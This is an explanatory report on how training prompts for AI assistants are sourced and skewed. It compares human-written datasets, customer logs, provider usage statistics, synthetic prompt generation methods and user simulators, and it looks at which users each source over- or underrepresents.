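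The subjects varied with the speaker. People over 55 were more likely than those under 25 to bring up elections or ask for travel advice, while the younger group asked more about relationships and finding work. A developer who recruits mostly young writers will therefore get fewer prompts about elections, whatever the instructions. The mix of subjects in PRISM doesn't show what people ordinarily ask about, because the instructions set aside two-thirds of the conversations for values and controversy, and a developer couldn't use it unchanged to train an email assistant. PRISM is useful because it records who wrote each prompt, which customer logs rarely do.

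### Professionals who write tasks from their own fields

All these collections needed little more than people who could write clearly. As models improved, developers began paying specialists for requests that general labelers could not come up with or check. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers for Project Mercury. They received $150 an hour to write prompts and build the kind of financial models that junior bankers produce for IPOs and restructurings.

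Developers publish very little about such training data, but tests made the same way suggest what it contains. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work, and many tasks include the spreadsheets, drawings or documents that a colleague would attach. A nurse or an engineer can supply a case that most labelers would never think of, along with the detail that makes it hard.

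Choosing which professions to include also determines which users are represented. OpenAI picked the sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and within them the mainly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay. APEX-Agents, a 2026 test from the recruiting company Mercor, is narrower and covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. On Coyne's evidence model, expertise is a good reason to trust someone's verdict on a response, but it does not follow that the expert's tasks should make up a large share of the prompts. A training set with the same proportions as APEX-Agents would contain nothing from a student asking what a letter of credit is or a tenant asking about a deposit.

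Professionals' tasks also tend to be clearer and more complete than real requests. Someone has to grade the response, so the writer states what the finished work should contain and attaches everything needed to produce it. GDPval's tasks allow a single attempt, with no chance to ask the client a question or revise a draft after comments. Labelers could not tell what the customer wanted in 7.9% of the prompts in InstructGPT's test set. A professional who wrote a task that unclear would probably be asked to fix it.

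## Which users and tasks do customer logs overrepresent?

Customer logs contain real requests, including unclear ones, but each log covers only the people who used a particular product and gives more weight to those who sent more prompts. An office worker who asks an assistant to shorten one email a month adds one prompt to that month's log, while a programmer who uses the same assistant all day can add hundreds.

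Whether a log overrepresents programmers depends on what the log is compared with. Programmers could make up a twentieth of a country's workers and a third of a product's users, but send half of the product's requests. An unfiltered log reflects their share of requests, so a developer who wants to match their share of users or workers has to adjust the data.

### What people ask for, by the providers' own counts

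OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish statistics on how people use their assistants. OpenAI's best-known study, the 2025 working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, covers about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models sorted the conversations, so no researcher read users' messages, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School. OpenAI (2026) has since extended this work into Signals, a series of statistics updated quarterly.

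In *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. These came from the Gemini app, AI Mode (the conversational part of Google's search engine) and Google's API for developers. For Claude, the latest figures are in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which also links usage to a survey of users.

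| | ChatGPT | Gemini app and AI Mode | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use for work | 28% in June 2025 | 13.5% in April 2026 | About 46% in February 2026 |
| Largest kinds of use | Practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing 24% | Leisure and socialising 26.4%, education 20.7%, household activities 11% | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| Users | Signals breaks messages down by declared age and by country | About a third of conversations are in English; the fifth of countries with the heaviest use has 11% of the world's people and 30% of conversations | Of about 9,700 surveyed users, 12% were women and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs |
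| Exclusions | Business, enterprise and education accounts; in Signals, also declared under-18s and users who opted out of training | Google Workspace, attached files, very short prompts, prompts that got no response, topics with fewer than ten users | Claude Code and API traffic, for kinds of use; people with fewer than five sessions, for the survey |

The topic shares for ChatGPT come from the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Its work share and the information on excluded accounts come from a press report, *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*. The work share for Claude is the 46% left after subtracting personal use (42%) and coursework (12%), as reported in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*.

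The kinds of use can't be compared across the row because each company sorts them by something different. OpenAI sorts by topic, Google by the activities in an American survey of how people spend their time, and Anthropic by what Claude produced. A question about how long to boil an egg would probably count as practical guidance for OpenAI, a household activity for Google and a recipe for Anthropic.

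The work shares are easier to compare, though the definitions differ there too. Iscenko and colleagues count study and job hunting as non-work, while Anthropic gives coursework its own category. That can't explain much of the gap, because adding Claude's coursework to its personal use gives 54% non-work, still far below Google's 86.5%. The products and their users must account for most of the difference. AI Mode is part of a search engine, and people use it for things they would otherwise have searched for.

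Sampling prompts in proportion to traffic would therefore give a developer a very different training set from each of these products. The office worker's email, for example, falls in the largest category of Claude's use but in a category that makes up about an eighth of Google's.

### Counts that depend on the date and the question

The figures also change quickly. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that non-work messages grew from 53% of ChatGPT use to over 70% in about a year. Nearly half of a prompt set sampled in mid-2024 would have been for work, so it would have overrepresented work a year later. On Claude, personal use rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic attributes part of this rise to new, more casual users. It also reports a fall in coursework, which it attributes partly to the winter holidays.

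The mix of requests also depends on the day the logs were collected. In the June figures, personal use made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

Google's two weeks of data ran from 6 to 19 April, which included the US tax filing deadline. Iscenko and colleagues found that government services and civic obligations, a category that includes paying taxes, took up almost twenty times as large a share of Americans' non-work conversations as of their time. They acknowledge that tax season may have made tax-related jobs more prominent in their data. It probably also explains some of the excess in government services. A training set drawn from the same two weeks would probably overrepresent requests about tax returns.

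Outsiders have had few ways to check any of this. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that opened in August 2026 and combines seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent. It holds 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people.

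The Observatory found that one provider's method drops 48% of the traffic as non-work. This is reasonable in a study of the labour market, but a set of training prompts based on the results would leave out almost half of what people ask, including students' requests and most questions about cooking. The Observatory's own sample has a different bias, since people who agree to share their conversations may well have less in them that they want to keep private.

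### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

Researchers without access to a company's logs mostly rely on a few public collections that attracted contributors in different ways. WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's GPT models on Hugging Face in return for permission to publish the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the demo page for Vicuna, an open model, and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. ShareChat, like ShareGPT, gathers publicly shared conversations, but from several chatbot platforms instead of only ChatGPT.

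The Hugging Face sample probably overrepresents people who build AI software, since they are the site's main users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena came to compare models, so some of their requests are probably tests rather than tasks. Shared conversations probably underrepresent routine work, such as cutting a supplier email from 300 words to 80, because people share conversations that turned out funny, impressive or alarming.

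Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured WildChat's skew by comparing the dataset with Microsoft's private logs of Bing Copilot, the assistant attached to its search engine, from April to September 2024. They grouped 11,905 Copilot users by the number of days each had used it, and had a language model label the subject of every conversation. WildChat doesn't identify its users, so they treated each scrambled internet address as one person. The table gives the share of conversations on some of these subjects. The figures for frequent users are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

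| Subject | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing and editing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Occasional WildChat users asked for programming help nearly three times as often as occasional Copilot users, and for creative writing six times as often. They asked about travel a fifth as often. Even Copilot's most frequent users asked for programming help and creative writing at rates well below WildChat's. Professional writing, which includes the office worker's email, was equally rare among occasional users of both products.

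Hicke and Tomlinson also compared the overall distribution of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. WildChat's distribution had a divergence of 0.28 from that of Copilot's occasional users and 0.19 from that of its frequent users. They conclude that WildChat overrepresents "power users", who use the assistant often and for more demanding tasks.

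WildChat also contains many requests that nobody typed by hand. The number of conversations per day rose sharply in its later months because large numbers of prompts arrived with the same wording around different pieces of text, asking, for example, for a translation or for the names of people and places in a passage. Presumably some visitors had connected their own software to the free service. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of these requests by stopping at September 2024, but the public dataset runs to July 2025, so a developer who samples it at random will train partly on automated requests.

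Bing Copilot is an unusual baseline because it belongs to a search engine. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the period and 49% at the end. Hicke and Tomlinson also included only people who used the English interface. Some of WildChat's excess of code and fiction would surely disappear in a comparison with ChatGPT or Claude. Internet addresses are also an unreliable way to identify users, because one person may have several. After filtering, WildChat had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each, so many frequent users may have been counted as occasional ones. This affects the comparison between activity groups but not the overall difference between the two datasets.

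Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes public datasets in nearly the opposite way, warning that they "skew toward more casual use". Both descriptions could be right, because skew depends on the dataset used for comparison. WildChat conversations may be more intensive than those with a search engine's chatbot and still more casual than those with Claude, nearly half of which are for work.

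Hicke and Tomlinson's data give little reason to expect that beginners will ask for the same things as power users once they have learned what an assistant can do, which weakens one defence of training on power users' requests. People who went on to use Copilot heavily behaved differently from the start, and individuals changed very little over the six months. Differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes within a person's own history. Copilot's users as a group did shift towards more complex tasks, but mainly because newcomers arrived with different habits. Six months is a short time, though, and individuals' habits may shift over several years.

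Public datasets can't tell us what OpenAI or Anthropic trains on, because a laboratory's private mix depends on its own traffic, sampling and filters. But the skew directly affects models trained on public prompts. For example, HelpSteer3-Preference takes prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT, so models trained on it inherit some version of the skew in those datasets' users.

### Telling datasets apart by what users typed

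Recent evidence suggests that balancing the data by category, the obvious remedy, fixes less than one would hope. For example, if WildChat has six times too much creative writing, a developer can discard five in six of those conversations and keep more of the travel questions.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested whether a program could tell which dataset a conversation came from using only the user's messages. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets: two releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a later collection from Chatbot Arena, ShareGPT, ShareChat and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They also deleted giveaways such as the placeholders that LMSYS-Chat-1M puts in place of names. A simple classifier identified the correct dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

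The classifier recognized HH-RLHF most often (86%), which fits with it being the only one of the seven datasets that came from paid crowdworkers. It recognized the larger WildChat release least often (26%), mostly because it confused that release with the smaller one.

In further tests on three of the datasets, the classifier reached 72.5% accuracy using all the user's messages and 68.8% using only the opening message. Given only the number of turns, it reached 36.4%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Ignoring capital letters barely lowered its accuracy. So the datasets differ mainly in what people ask for and how they word it, and this difference is present from the first request.

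Suh and Chang then balanced the datasets in pairs. They labelled each conversation with the AI Observatory's categories, which cover what the user wants done, the topic, and how later messages relate to earlier ones. They selected equal numbers of conversations from each dataset, with the same distribution of categories and lengths, and trained a new classifier on this selection.

| Pair | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
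|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so matching removed only a small part of what the classifier had been using. Matching in reverse worked much better. When Suh and Chang selected conversations that the classifier scored alike, without looking at the categories, most of the category differences also disappeared. Between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, the gap in what users wanted done fell from 13 percentage points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 expected from random variation.

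Balancing by category has this limit because it changes only the weights $w_g$ in the average reward, not the prompts within each group. Suppose a developer raises the share of email requests in a set taken from WildChat to match the share in an office. The requests still come from people who found a free chatbot on a site for AI developers. They may include plenty of messages to open-source maintainers and hardly any to suppliers about a late delivery.

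High accuracy doesn't mean that the differences are large or that they matter for training, because a classifier can rely on small habits of wording that may not affect a model trained on both datasets. Some of the differences could also come from when the data were collected, since people in 2025 had different models and different news to ask about. The two WildChat releases come from the same service, yet a classifier could still tell them apart 62.8% of the time after Suh and Chang removed the overlap.

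The experiment shows that two sets of prompts with the same mix of topics and tasks do not necessarily represent the same users, although this is a common inference. Suh and Chang also found that programs trained on these datasets to imitate users reproduced the signatures, so the differences are at least large enough for a model to learn.

### From a user to a training set

Every log passes through several stages of selection before a developer trains on it. Each stage keeps some fraction of each group's requests, so the fraction that reaches training is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. The example below uses invented figures and starts with equal numbers of office workers and programmers.

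| Stage | Office workers | Programmers | Office workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who might use the assistant | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| People who have access and try it | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| People who keep using it | 400 | 720 | 36% |
| Requests per month, at 20 and 100 each | 8,000 | 72,000 | 10% |
| Requests outside company contracts | 4,000 | 64,800 | 6% |
| Requests from users who haven't opted out | 3,600 | 48,600 | 7% |
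| Requests that pass the filters | 2,400 | 43,740 | 5% |

Office workers are half the people but account for only a twentieth of the prompts, though nobody chose to favor programmers. The largest cause is the difference in requests per person. Even if both groups had sent the same number of requests, office workers would still have accounted for only just over a fifth of the prompts.

Wealth most clearly influences who appears in customer logs. Even after adjusting for Gemini's popularity in each country, Iscenko and colleagues found that the fifth of countries with the lightest use had about 17% of the world's people and 2% of the conversations. Counting only people with internet access nearly triples the figure for Sub-Saharan Africa but doesn't close the gap. Within the United States, an occupation with 1% higher median pay has over 2.5% more work-related use. Language also matters, because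 if a product doesn't support a country's main language, its logs contain only the residents who can manage in another one, and only the subjects they can discuss in it.

Customer logs overrepresent people who keep coming back. A person who gives up after a bad first answer leaves one request, while someone who got a good answer may leave a thousand. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's frequent users completed more of their tasks. They advise caution about that measure because two people judging completion agreed on only 62% of conversations, and the model's labels often reflected how concrete the request was. If the finding holds, logs also overrepresent people who already knew how to ask. Someone who pastes an email and types "fix" would be less likely to return than someone who asks for 80 words with the delivery date in the first line.

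Customer logs overrepresent heavy users. Frequent Copilot users appear on more days, hold more conversations per day and send more messages in each one. Suppose one person uses an assistant once and sends two messages, while another has two conversations a day for 30 days, with five messages in each. The second person counts 60 times as much in a sample of conversations and 150 times as much in a sample of messages. InstructGPT's cap of about 200 prompts per organisation limited this dominance, and developers could also weight users in other ways.

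Companies often pay for contracts that keep their employees' conversations out of training, and provider statistics tend to omit these conversations too. OpenAI acknowledges that Signals covers only consumer use and probably underrepresents work at large organisations. Google doesn't log the content of paid API requests. Work makes up a smaller share of conversations in rich countries than in many poor ones. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that this difference could be an artefact, if more employers in rich countries buy company accounts, which are missing from the data.

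Leaving out company accounts distorts some figures far more than others. Suppose these accounts sent 30 messages for every 100 from consumers, all of them for work. Counting them would raise the work share of ChatGPT messages from 28% to 45%. Writing makes up about 40% of work messages, according to UNU. If company accounts followed that pattern, writing's share of all messages would rise only from 24% to about 28%. A developer who trained on consumer logs alone would therefore get roughly the right amount of writing, but too little of the kind people do at work.

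Signals excludes users who have opted out of training, and the 2025 study of ChatGPT that it extends probably did too. The statistics therefore describe ChatGPT's users slightly less accurately, but they better describe the logs that OpenAI could train on. Because the excluded users' requests aren't counted, nobody outside the company can tell which tasks are underrepresented as a result. Programmers may be more likely to find the opt-out setting, as in the invented example, but so may people who want to discuss a diagnosis or a divorce.

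Google's researchers dropped prompts of fewer than ten tokens. "What is a letter of credit?" is about seven, so a user who asked only that would not be counted. They also dropped prompts that got no response, including those that broke Google's rules, and any cluster of similar conversations with fewer than ten users. Iscenko and colleagues note that the cluster filter makes the data look less linguistically diverse than real use. The filter protects privacy, but it disproportionately excludes people whose requests are unusual.

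These filters are for a statistical report, and a developer choosing training data will use others. But any rule that removes short, rare or unanswered requests also removes some kinds of user. The definition of a record can also have this effect. Google left attached files out of its sample, so a request to shorten an attached email would have been recorded as three words without the email, and the length filter would then have removed it.

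### Models attract the users they serve well

Users shape the training set, and training in turn affects who uses the product next. If a model is good at programming, programmers choose it and send it more code. The developer's logs then contain a larger share of code, and training on them improves the model's programming further. If the model writes stilted emails, people who want help with email go elsewhere, so the developer sees few email requests and has little reason to improve the model's emails.

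A small advantage can compound over rounds of training. If code made up 20% of requests and grew 10% faster than everything else after each round, it would make up 44% after twelve rounds, even if nobody had decided to specialise in it.

People in computing and mathematical jobs make up about 30% of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey, but 4% of American employment. The Decoder reports that coding was still the largest use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. Techzine observed that Claude's popularity with programmers skews Anthropic's statistics on AI in the economy.

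These figures can't establish the whole loop, however. Techzine noted that programmers preferred Claude even though other tools often scored higher on benchmarks, so they had reasons besides measured skill. Claude's coding ability also may not come from customer logs, because programs can be checked automatically, which lets a developer train on coding problems that no customer sent. To measure the loop, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the latest logs and see whether different users stayed.

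Early users' tasks can also become a smaller share of the logs. Newer users of ChatGPT and Claude have brought more personal requests, as one would expect once enthusiasts have adopted a product. A product's success can also move a task out of the logs where it first appeared. Anthropic's March report describes coding moving from the ordinary chat product to Claude Code, a separate tool for programmers. A developer that drew its prompts only from the chat product would see demand for code fall while programmers were using the model more.

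## Whose requests do synthetic prompts imitate?

A developer that wants requests its customers never send can generate them with a language model. The model isn't writing them to get a real task done, such as shortening an email, so they resemble requests in its instructions or training data.

### Growing tasks from seeds

The best-known recipe starts from examples. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, turned 175 seed tasks into 52,445 instructions using GPT-3 as it stood after pretraining. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the seeds, each of which was an instruction with one worked example. Every round then had four steps:

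1. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 judged whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because otherwise the inputs leaned towards one answer. For example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences for a task about spotting grammatical errors.
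4. Filters removed instructions that closely matched the wording of an existing one, or that mentioned things GPT-3 couldn't process, such as pictures.

People influenced the generated instructions mainly by choosing the seed tasks. Six of the eight examples in every round came from the same 175 seeds, so a few researchers' idea of a useful request influenced the whole collection. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a later method for generating instructions, also starts from these seeds. Classification made up 22% of the generated instructions, compared with 3.5% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, although the two projects may have defined the category differently.

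GPT-3 fine-tuned on this data came within five percentage points of an early InstructGPT model on 252 new tasks based on everyday uses such as email. That is impressive for a method that used no customer requests, but members of the same team wrote the test tasks and judged the answers. Improvement nearly stopped after about 16,000 of the 52,000 instructions. Wang, Kordi and colleagues expect the method to help most with tasks common in pretraining text and to be brittle on unusual ones.

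### Starting from an invented person

Persona methods vary the person instead of the task. A developer supplies a short description, such as "a nurse on night shifts in Manila", and asks a model for a request that this person might make. Different descriptions should lead to different requests, which helps avoid thousands of near-copies.

Tencent AI Lab's PersonaHub has a billion persona descriptions drawn from web data, according to *Polypersona* (2025), which uses a subset of them to generate survey answers. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a study of invented shoppers, notes that PersonaHub's public release of 200,000 personas contains no search queries. A persona therefore specifies who is asking, such as a nurse in Manila, but the model still has to generate what that nurse would want using whatever its training data contained about nurses and Manila.

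Here the developer chooses the mix of people. *PersonaFactory* (2026) takes each person's region and attitude to AI from a grid and has a model write a profile consistent with both. A model then rewrites the user's side of existing chats to suit the profile. If a grid gave eight regions equal shares, Oceania would supply as many users as South Asia, which has far more people.

Matching the grid to a real population is difficult. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that data about real people is scattered across separate datasets that can't be recombined into whole individuals. A census might count the nurses in a city without recording how many of them distrust AI. *Synthia* (2025) builds its personas from real Bluesky posts to reduce demographic bias, but the personas then reflect the people who post on Bluesky.

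*Persona Generators* (2026) tries to cover the full range of possible opinions, including hostile ones that assistants normally avoid expressing, rather than represent typical users. This helps find where a product fails. As a training mix, it would give rare opinions far more weight than they have among users.

### Letting a tuned model write the user's turn

An assistant receives each request inside a fixed template. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 assistants only the opening marker. Because an assistant is still a text predictor, each one continued with what normally comes next, a request. One example in the paper is a question about what material to use for building a nest.

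When the model ended its turn, the program saved the request, placed it in the complete template and had the same model answer it. Random sampling made each request different. Repeating the process produced 3 million prompts with responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at about $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version, at about $1.10 per thousand.

Magpie needs no seeds or personas, but people still choose the source model, the amount of randomness and the filters. More randomness made the requests harder and more varied but slightly lowered their quality. Most of Xu and colleagues' filters end by keeping the prompts with the longest responses, so a request to cut an email to 80 words would rank low. A developer can also steer the output by adding a background instruction, such as that the assistant is a mathematics chatbot or answers in Chinese.

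Without steering, more than half of the larger model's requests were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. A safety classifier flagged fewer than 1% of the examples as potentially harmful, and about one in 10,000 for sexual content. These shares don't necessarily reveal the mix that Meta used for fine-tuning, which is private.

The experiment shows that a tuned model can produce a wide range of usable requests when given only the marker, but not where those requests come from. Developers usually mask the prompt during fine-tuning, so this training doesn't directly teach a model to write requests. Xu and colleagues suspect that models still keep an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions", but they left this for future research.

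Some indirect evidence supports the idea. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well models predict the messages that real users typed in WildChat. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Perplexity was 98 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after pretraining alone and 26 for the assistant that Meta fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning evidently made users' messages easier to predict, though part of the gain may come from familiarity with the chat format. The assistant was still much worse at predicting them than a model trained directly on WildChat users' messages, which reached 5.6.

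Magpie's shares could also have other causes. The pretraining text may have included published chatbot conversations, and safety training may have made some requests less likely regardless of how often they appeared in the tuning set. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a model on a known mix, such as 20% emails and 5% tax questions, and see whether Magpie returned the same shares. Without such a test, Magpie's output is only weak evidence about Meta's prompts.

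Xu and colleagues also compared Magpie with Self-Instruct. They had the smaller Llama 3 assistant generate 100,000 examples by each method and fine-tuned the same pretrained model on each set. A GPT model then judged each fine-tuned model's answers against a reference model's, and the table shows how often each fine-tuned model won.

| Test | Reference model | Magpie | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
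| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | GPT-4 Turbo | 20.17% | 7.21% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | GPT-4 Turbo | 21.33% | 5.18% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Llama 3 8B assistant | 46.82% | 17.86% |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 | 15.7% | 4.0% |

The paper's explanation is that most Self-Instruct prompts followed patterns in the seeds and so lacked variety. But the responses probably differed too, since in the official Self-Instruct recipe a model writes answers by imitating short worked examples, while in Magpie it answers in an ordinary chat. So the prompts may explain only part of the gap. Magpie's full datasets also outscored several collections of human-written prompts on these tests.

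Magpie's default mix was weak in mathematics because few of the requests called for reasoning. A model trained on 300,000 filtered examples scored 47.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 71.7% for Meta's own assistant. Xu and colleagues then added 150,000 prompts that they had steered towards mathematics, code and reasoning, and the score rose to 63.1%.

### Planning, writing and filtering

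Newer recipes add a planning step before writing each prompt and more elaborate checks afterward. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) used a filter to select 4,000 seed prompts from 20,000 WildChat prompts. A model sorted the seeds into eight categories, such as storytelling and programming. It then read two seeds from the same category, listed what they had in common, planned a similar prompt and wrote it.

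The model wrote 32 candidate prompts from each pair of seeds. It then generated several responses to each candidate, and a reward model scored them. Each candidate received the score of its worst response, and only the highest-scoring of the 32 was kept. This rule favours requests that a model rarely answers badly, so it probably removes vague requests along with nonsensical ones.

Yu and colleagues noticed that a single cutoff score for all prompts would have changed the mix of topics, because typical scores differ between topics. They avoided this by choosing the best candidate from each pair. Models trained on the chosen prompts did better on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than models trained on the WildChat prompts or on Self-Instruct data. The chosen prompts are still based on requests from WildChat's users, so they will tend to reflect those users' interest in code and fiction.

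In *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent runs the whole process. For computer science questions, the agent gives a research paper to a "challenger" model, which writes a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme. A small model and a much larger one each answer the question three times, and a judge marks their answers. The agent accepts the question only if the large model averages at least 0.65 out of 1, the small one scores below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2. Otherwise, the agent sends the challenger feedback on what went wrong, and the challenger writes another question.

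An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds produced a question that was too easy. The small model then trained on 1,300 of these questions by reinforcement learning. Its score on a test of similar questions rose from 0.366 to 0.632, compared with 0.500 after training on the same number of CoT-Self-Instruct questions. It also did better on a test of CoT-Self-Instruct questions. However, the same model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions and marked the answers in both training and testing.

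People choose the source documents, the two models and the standard for acceptance. The loop selects prompts for difficulty, regardless of demand. However many customers want to know "What is a letter of credit?", the loop would almost certainly reject the question, because a small model can answer it nearly as well as a large one.

### Models that play the user

Most of these methods produce single requests, but real users also reply "still too long" or change their minds. To generate a whole conversation, a developer has one model play the user and another the assistant. The simulated user receives a goal, such as shortening an email to a supplier, and writes a message. It then responds to each reply until it signals that it is done. In most projects, the simulated user is an ordinary assistant told to act like a person.

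Naous and colleagues found that assistants are bad at imitating users. A detector of AI-written text gave real users' opening messages a 90% chance of being human on average, and those of role-playing assistants at most 3%. The assistants rarely ended a conversation where the real user had. They also slipped back into their usual role of answering questions. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the other side said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer 61% of the time. Larger assistants were no better overall than smaller ones.

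*Flipping the Dialogue* instead trains a user simulator on the user's side of WildChat conversations. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, completed 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% with the trained simulator. The simulator's requests were less direct and often included extra demands, such as a particular name for a function. They also left out more of the necessary information, so some of the failures may be due to the simulator's errors as well as its realism.

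In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues compared 24 user simulators with the real users in 10,000 WildChat conversations, half about coding and half about writing. They gave each simulator the goal of each real user and had a model describe how the real and simulated users behaved, including how they made requests and gave feedback. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the real and simulated users' shares across the clusters. As a baseline, they compared two sets of real users with similar goals.

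| Who played the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue* | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulators were nearly nine times as far from real users as the baseline on coding, and about twenty times as far on writing. The result in the last row may be too favourable, because that simulator's training data overlapped with the test conversations. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some behaviour well, such as rejecting a solution or asking for an alternative. But it missed the terse, businesslike orders real users give, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they mostly leave out.

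Part of the gap may come from the use of different assistant models. The real users had talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model, whose replies may have led to different reactions. But this doesn't easily explain the surplus of pleasantries.

The tidiness may be adjustable. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the user's role from the assistant's. They asked the model to request help with flat-pack furniture. Pushing its activity towards the user's role produced two short sentences, while pushing it the other way produced a paragraph about checking the parts, aligning the joints and tightening the fasteners. But in longer conversations, pushing towards the user's role exaggerated user behaviour beyond that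 of real people.

An unrealistic simulator matters for fine-tuning only if it makes the resulting assistant worse. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. They asked 283 people to work on writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on WildChat users won 58.1%.

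Giving a role-playing model varied personas improved the assistant trained with it, but a simulator trained on real users improved it more. On a benchmark of real WildChat tasks, the original assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with a plain role-playing model raised this to 53.6%, a version with varied personas to 57.7%, and the simulator trained on real users to 61.5%. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant further gain.

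### Rare tasks and ordinary users

Synthetic prompts are most useful when a developer knows which requests are missing. Suppose an assistant must preserve every legal deadline when it shortens an email, but hardly any logged emails contain one. A model can write 5,000 suitable emails for less than six dollars at Magpie's rates, and the developer can set the exact share that involve deadlines, angry suppliers or Korean. Customers also don't have to give up real emails, though this privacy advantage is weaker when the seeds come from logs, unless the developer generates the prompts under a formal privacy guarantee.

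Synthetic prompts are less useful for finding out which requests are missing. A model asked for typical requests returns what its training and instructions made likely, so a task that was rare in those will usually stay rare. A large number of prompts can hide this, as the plateau in Self-Instruct suggests. Switching between models may not help much, since Mehri and colleagues found that many of their simulators behaved more like one another than like real users.

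Generated requests also tend to specify too much. A model may write "Please shorten this email to 80 words, keeping the delivery date and a polite tone", where an office worker would paste the email and type "shorter". Training on such detailed requests gives an assistant little practice in working out what someone wants or in asking them.

How much this matters depends on the task. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of simulator in mathematics or coding, where success depends mainly on solving the problem. In editing, which would include our email, practice with the simulator trained on real users led to a score about ten percentage points higher. Generating most mathematics prompts is therefore reasonable, but doing the same for emails is riskier. However, a more realistic simulator must be trained on logs, and this one reflects the skew in WildChat's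 users.

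## What have developers published about the prompts they train on?

Outsiders can learn how a developer combined customers' requests, prompts written for pay and generated prompts only if the developer publishes the mix. A few developers release all their prompts, with counts. The companies behind the most widely used assistants name their sources in a few sentences but don't say what share of the prompts came from each.

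In 2022, OpenAI broke down InstructGPT's prompts by source and task. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gave shares by task, but no overall count or shares by source. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes a model for businesses, lists human annotators, specialist data vendors and synthetic data among its sources.

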